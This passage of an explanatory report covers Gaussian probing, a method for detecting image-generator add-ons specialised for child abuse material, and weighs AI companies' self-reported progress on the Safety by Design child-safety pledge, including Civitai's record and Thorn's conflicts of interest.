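4. A classifier, trained on the signatures of add-ons whose type is known, labels the new one as harmless, adult or specialised for CSAM.

A simpler approach would be to classify the numbers stored in the add-on file, but the researchers found that this could work for the wrong reason. Adult add-ons on a public sharing site tended to make larger changes to the base model than harmless ones, and the simpler classifier had learned to use the size of the change. When the researchers standardised that size, the classifier became much less accurate at separating adult from harmless add-ons, while Gaussian probing remained accurate. An offender could disguise the size of the change far more easily than what the add-on does.

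Authorised organisations kept control of the CSAM-specialised add-ons used in the main test, and the researchers never possessed them. The researchers compared these add-ons with about a thousand harmless and adult add-ons from the public site. Gaussian probing identified every CSAM-specialised add-on for all three image generators studied.

| Image generator | CSAM add-ons tested | Caught | Harmless add-ons wrongly flagged | Miss rate the result can't rule out |
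|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 18 | 18 | Under 1% | Up to 15% |
| Middle | 34 | 34 | Under 1% | Up to 8% |
| Largest | 74 | 74 | 4.21% | Up to 4% |

The last column is calculated from the sample sizes. If the method missed 15% of such add-ons, it would still catch all 18 in a sample about one time in twenty (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the samples are typical of what offenders make. Outsiders can't judge that, because the researchers withheld how they obtained and verified the add-ons to avoid helping anyone find them.

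The classifier also labelled about 2% to 4% of adult add-ons as CSAM-specialised. Suriyakumar and colleagues think some of these may be correct detections of add-ons trained partly on abuse images. They treat the flagged harmless add-ons in the table as true errors. At the highest rate, a site that screened 100,000 harmless add-ons would wrongly flag about 4,200. A moderator can check a flagged photograph by looking at it, but can't lawfully check a flagged add-on by generating what it was made for. The moderator would have to rely on the add-on's description, sample pictures and uploader's history, or pass it to an authorised body.

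The researchers present their results as evidence that the categories can be told apart in their data, and do not claim near-perfect detection in everyday use. They tested only one way of disguising an add-on. Because of computing and security limits, they could use only four noise samples for the largest generator, compared with 512 for the others. The method is designed to detect add-ons trained directly on abuse material, so it doesn't cover harmful abilities that arise when users combine several innocent-looking files. The researchers have also not yet shown that it can assess a base model.

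Even so, Gaussian probing gives hosts a way to screen uploads before anyone downloads them. Until now they have mostly depended on reports from users or on lists of known harmful models. Those lists use cryptographic hashes, so they miss a file that has been changed even slightly. Gaussian probing can recognise a file that nobody has reported, but only on sites that choose to use it. It does not check add-ons that offenders pass directly to one another.

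## Have the companies kept their commitments?

Companies voluntarily pledge to follow the Safety by Design measures. Most of the evidence on whether they have done so comes from their own survey answers, which Portnoff turned into public progress reports.

### The pledge

The pledge grew out of a working group that began in July 2023. Ten companies signed in April 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July 2024. Civitai runs a site where people share image generators and add-ons for them, Metaphysic makes AI video for film studios, and Invoke offers image-generation software both as a paid service and as open source. Hugging Face and the AI developer Inflection helped write the paper behind the pledge but did not sign it.

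Some of the nine commitments are loosely worded. Companies promised to deploy measures against misuse "such as considering incorporating watermarking", and then only "as technically feasible". A company could keep that part of the promise by considering watermarking and never adding it. Companies could also sign up to the commitments with or without the 23 detailed measures, and Thorn's annual report for April 2024 to April 2025 does not list which companies chose each option.

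Thorn (2025) describes three ways of holding companies to account, none of which includes a penalty for a company that signs the commitments and does nothing. Thorn publishes progress reports so that the public can apply pressure. It works with standards bodies, which would give outside auditors something to check companies against. It also explains to lawmakers what is technically feasible.

Thorn recommended that every signatory report quarterly, but only Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke agreed. The other eight chose to report once a year. Thorn has since moved everyone to annual reports, "for all companies who choose to participate", although the companies had originally agreed to report.

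### Civitai's first year

Civitai's record is the most useful one, because the company reported repeatedly and let Thorn compare its answers with its commitments.

In July 2024, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) found no gap in Civitai's work on one of its nine commitments. The company had partly met four and not started two. The other two didn't apply because it trains no models of its own. Civitai had sent NCMEC 72 reports in the first half of the year but couldn't say how many concerned images made on its servers and how many concerned uploads. In October it reported no further progress, citing other priorities.

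According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2025), by January 2025 Civitai had met another of its commitments by starting to scan the images its servers generated. It had not yet started work on content provenance or begun asking people who upload models to document their child safety measures. By the annual report, it was adding metadata to every image generated on its platform, but Thorn considers this metadata too easy to remove.

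| Civitai's totals since April 2024 | January 2025 report | Annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Violating prompts detected | 252,511 | 338,292 |
| Warnings shown to users | 1,262,555 | 1,691,460 |
| AIG-CSAM found among generated images | 178 | 191 |
| Models removed as optimised for AIG-CSAM | 183 | 258 |
| Accounts banned | 17,436 | 21,842 |

Civitai said the January figure for prompts was 0.027% of all requests, or about one in 3,700. That implies roughly 935 million requests in under ten months, more than any team of moderators could read.

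In both reports, the number of warnings is exactly five times the number of violating prompts. Civitai says the number of warnings is higher because it warns users before establishing their intent. That would explain why there are more warnings than prompts, but it is unlikely to produce exactly the same ratio twice, so the company probably calculated one number from the other. In October 2024 Civitai said it had blocked more than 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AIG-CSAM, but the annual report gives a lower total of 380 since April 2024. The company had said in January that it was changing how it tracked these attempts.

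At the end of the year, as at the beginning, the most serious gap was that Civitai did not assess new models for their ability to produce AIG-CSAM before hosting them and had not systematically assessed those already on its site. It relied heavily on user reports, which had to include evidence that the model had made the offending image. For AIG-CSAM, such evidence may itself be illegal to create or keep.

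Civitai blamed a lack of automated tools and hardware. It had looked into running models on preset prompts and scanning the results, but such testing is legally risky in the US. Gaussian probing would avoid generating the images, but Portnoff and her co-authors did not publish it until 2026.

Civitai's delay in adopting hash matching is harder to excuse, since the technology was well established. In July 2024 the company was trying to license Microsoft's matching software to check images against NCMEC's list of known CSAM, and according to the annual report it was still trying. Civitai also said in January that it would have accuracy figures for its new prompt filter in time for the next report, but that report contains the same promise and no figures.

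### What the larger developers disclosed

The annual report was the first to cover the other eight signatories. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI supplied only links to their own reports. The rest answered Thorn's survey, some in much more detail than others.

| Company | Main disclosures | Missing from Thorn's annual report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools that scan uploads and outputs; human review of every flagged image and video | Counts of violating prompts, CSAM uploads or reports to NCMEC |
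| Google | Over 700,000 model responses evaluated in 2024; over 600 CSAM uploads reported | How many responses failed; how much CSAM it found in training data |
| Meta | Which models' training data it filtered, and which sources it exempts | Counts of any kind for its AI products; test results |
| Anthropic | 859 CSAM uploads reported; all models tested | Test results |
| Mistral AI | No CSAM uploads detected; all training data filtered for nudity | Accuracy of its classifiers; number of violating prompts |
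| Stability AI | A link to its own transparency report | Survey answers |

OpenAI describes the most layers of protection. It scans uploaded images and video for known and new CSAM, tries to recognise when a picture shows a minor, and restricts how such pictures can be edited. Its search tool blocks web addresses where the IWF has confirmed abuse images. But OpenAI gave Thorn no counts of what these tools had caught, and it pointed to performance figures only for the tool that recognises minors. It said it takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content from its training data, but didn't describe those steps.

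Google gave more figures, though many are about its search engine and other services rather than generative AI. It wrote more than 19,000 prompts designed to provoke violations and used tests like these to evaluate 700,000 responses. It did not say how many responses failed, so these figures show how much testing it did but not how often its models produced violating content. Google also said it had found "a number of instances" of CSAM while preparing training data in 2025 and had reported them to NCMEC.

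Meta filters the data it uses in research for CSAM, except for datasets that people have fully reviewed and data from platforms where it has evidence of standard protections. Part of that evidence is whether a platform publicly says that it screens for CSAM, so Meta's assurance to Thorn about data from these platforms depends partly on the platforms' own public statements.

A year after signing, Anthropic was still setting up hash matching for its training data and had begun applying a general filter for sexual content to images collected from the web. By its own account, it had not finished work on one of the measures Thorn rates most highly. The immediate risk was smaller than at a company that makes image generators, because Anthropic's models produced no images, video or audio in the reporting period.

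Mistral AI reported that it had checked 100% of its datasets. Thorn added in a footnote that the figure refers to filtering for nudity, which can miss CSAM with unusual characteristics and exploitative pictures of clothed children. Mistral supplies image generation through another developer, Black Forest Labs, and had not confirmed what protections that company uses or started scanning its own models' outputs for abuse material. Its count of zero CSAM uploads could therefore mean either that few of its users were offenders or that it missed them.

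Stability AI's absence from the survey matters because the company is known for open-weight image generators. Safety by Design requires the most of such models before release, and filtering worked worst for them in the tests by Creţu and colleagues.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Thorn says in each report that it has not confirmed, investigated or audited what companies told it. In the annual report, it also let companies choose whether to have their answers compared with their commitments. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic accepted a full comparison, and Mistral accepted a partial one. The report includes no comparison for OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic. The companies with the longest lists of failings are therefore the ones that agreed to have Thorn list them, and ranking the signatories by published gaps would penalize them for agreeing.

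Invoke said it had never found a case in which its prompt filter missed an abusive request and the user went unreported. But the company wasn't scanning the images its service produced, so it had little chance of noticing a miss. It also has no data from the open-source version of its software, which people run on their own machines.

Companies also report different things to NCMEC. Invoke sent NCMEC a report for each of the 3,302 violating prompts it detected. Civitai detected 338,292 and sent 191 reports about the images its generators produced, roughly one for every 1,770 prompts, because it reports only when a reviewer confirms AIG-CSAM. If Civitai had followed Invoke's practice, its reports alone would have outnumbered the roughly 182,000 that NCMEC received in 2025 about people possessing, generating or trying to generate AIG-CSAM.

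In its review of the first year, Thorn celebrated hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and hundreds of removed models, and concluded that Safety by Design "is effective" when companies implement it rigorously. Only Civitai and Invoke gave Thorn a count of violating prompts for the annual report, and Civitai accounts for 99% of their total. The removals are good evidence that Civitai took down models nobody should host, but they don't establish how many it missed or whether the people who had used them found copies elsewhere. Civitai's total for violating prompts doubled between October 2024 and January 2025, which could mean more offenders, more users or a better filter.

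The reports are still useful. Without them, few people outside Civitai would know that it hosted models without assessing them, and the company's lack of progress from one report to the next is informative even if every number is slightly wrong. The failures that companies report are more credible than the successes, because companies seldom invent failures.

Thorn published the annual report in October 2025, six months after the period it covers ended. As of August 2026, Thorn's progress page listed no second annual report, which would be due that October on the same timetable.

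### Pressure from outside the pledge

Civitai made its largest change in May 2025, a month after the annual report's period ended, when it banned models made to depict real people. The company did not attribute the ban to Safety by Design. It cited payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai's card payment processor cut it off the same month, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports.

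The ban covers far more than child abuse, but it is directly relevant to one of the harms Portnoff describes, since offenders also build models of particular children. Research on the site from before the ban, summarised in Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn, authorities stepping in*, found that 86% of deepfake requests involved add-ons and that more than half of all requests observed were for sexually explicit content.

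Many of the banned models remained available online. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users organised to copy the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. A host that has signed the pledge can remove models from its own site, but users can easily move the files to a host that has not signed.

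Payment companies may have less influence over Civitai since then. Sogni's *Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page, says that in April 2026 Civitai moved its full catalogue and mature content to a second site that accepts only cryptocurrency. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* lists updates involving both sites. Backpage made a similar switch in 2015 after Visa and Mastercard withdrew.

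The commitments apply only to companies that make them, as the Grok images of early 2026 showed. Users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had it produce sexualised images of real people, some of them minors. Safety by Design asks developers to test for this before release and to block such outputs afterwards. But xAI was not among the signatories in the annual report, so it had made no promise to Thorn and did not have to report to Thorn on its safeguards. A voluntary pledge tends to attract companies that already want to be seen taking the problem seriously.

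### Standards and law

Thorn's work on standards and law is meant to reach companies that have not signed the pledge. Its main project is a recommended practice at IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard. It covers all generative models, open or closed, from development to maintenance. IEEE approved the project in March 2024, shortly before the other companies signed the pledge. Michael Simpson, who wrote the annual report with Portnoff, chairs the working group.

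The working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot. IEEE's later list, *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children*, gives a 2026 approval year for a recommended practice on AI governance but none for this one, which suggests that it was still awaiting approval. Even an approved recommended practice would be advisory. It would still be useful because a customer, insurer or regulator could ask an auditor whether a company follows it, which nobody can do with a survey answer.

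Thorn has also worked through governments:

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited Thorn to comment early on AI 100-4, its guidance on reducing the risks of synthetic content.
- In the European Union, Thorn contributed to the code of practice for the AI Act. Thorn says its input helped to secure two provisions. One has companies keep a record of the steps they take to clear CSAM out of their training data, and the other has them class such material as a systemic risk.
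- With the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Thorn released a safety protocol that builds on the Safety by Design measures and adds practices for newer kinds of misuse.

The EU code has the strongest legal backing. Companies choose whether to sign it, but it helps them meet binding duties in the AI Act. The prospect of regulation gave Mistral a firmer reason to act, but also a reason to delay some of its work. Mistral told Thorn that it was subject to the act and would align its model testing with it. It also said it was waiting for the act's final details before settling its approach to provenance and adding child safety information to its model documentation. It had already promised Thorn in April 2024 that it would work on both.

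### Thorn's business with the companies

Thorn sells detection software to the industry whose progress it reports on. OpenAI uses Thorn's CSAM classifier and its Safer product on both uploads and outputs. Mistral used Safer's hash matching and then stopped. In its October 2025 review, Thorn urges developers to use specialised CSAM detection tools and also promotes Safer and its own consulting. A critic can fairly object that the organisation defining good practice earns money when companies follow its advice.

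The advice doesn't depend on Thorn's sales, however. General nudity filters do miss some abuse material, and the annual report also describes free detection tools from Google. Much of what Thorn asks for, such as delisting "nudify" services or assessing models before hosting them, requires none of its products. Its published findings don't obviously favour customers either. Thorn saw no gap in Mistral's stress-testing after Mistral had dropped Safer, and it listed several gaps at Invoke, which uses Thorn's list of known harmful models.

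A more troubling conflict is that Thorn depends on the companies' cooperation. It needs them to keep answering its surveys, and some are also customers or possible customers, so it could lose both access and income if it grades them severely. Thorn attributes the choice of reporting formats to differences in companies' resources, confidentiality constraints and existing reports. That reasonably explains why a small charity-led initiative would accept links from Microsoft or Amazon, but doing so left the largest companies ungraded.

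Thorn discloses much of what a reader needs to see the problem. The annual report names the companies that use Thorn's tools and says that all the data are self-reported. Its methodology statement covers the accuracy of the data but not Thorn's commercial relationships with the companies. Thorn has itself called for independent evaluation of models, arguing that outsiders notice what internal teams miss. An outside audit of the progress reports would answer the objection better than any disclosure.
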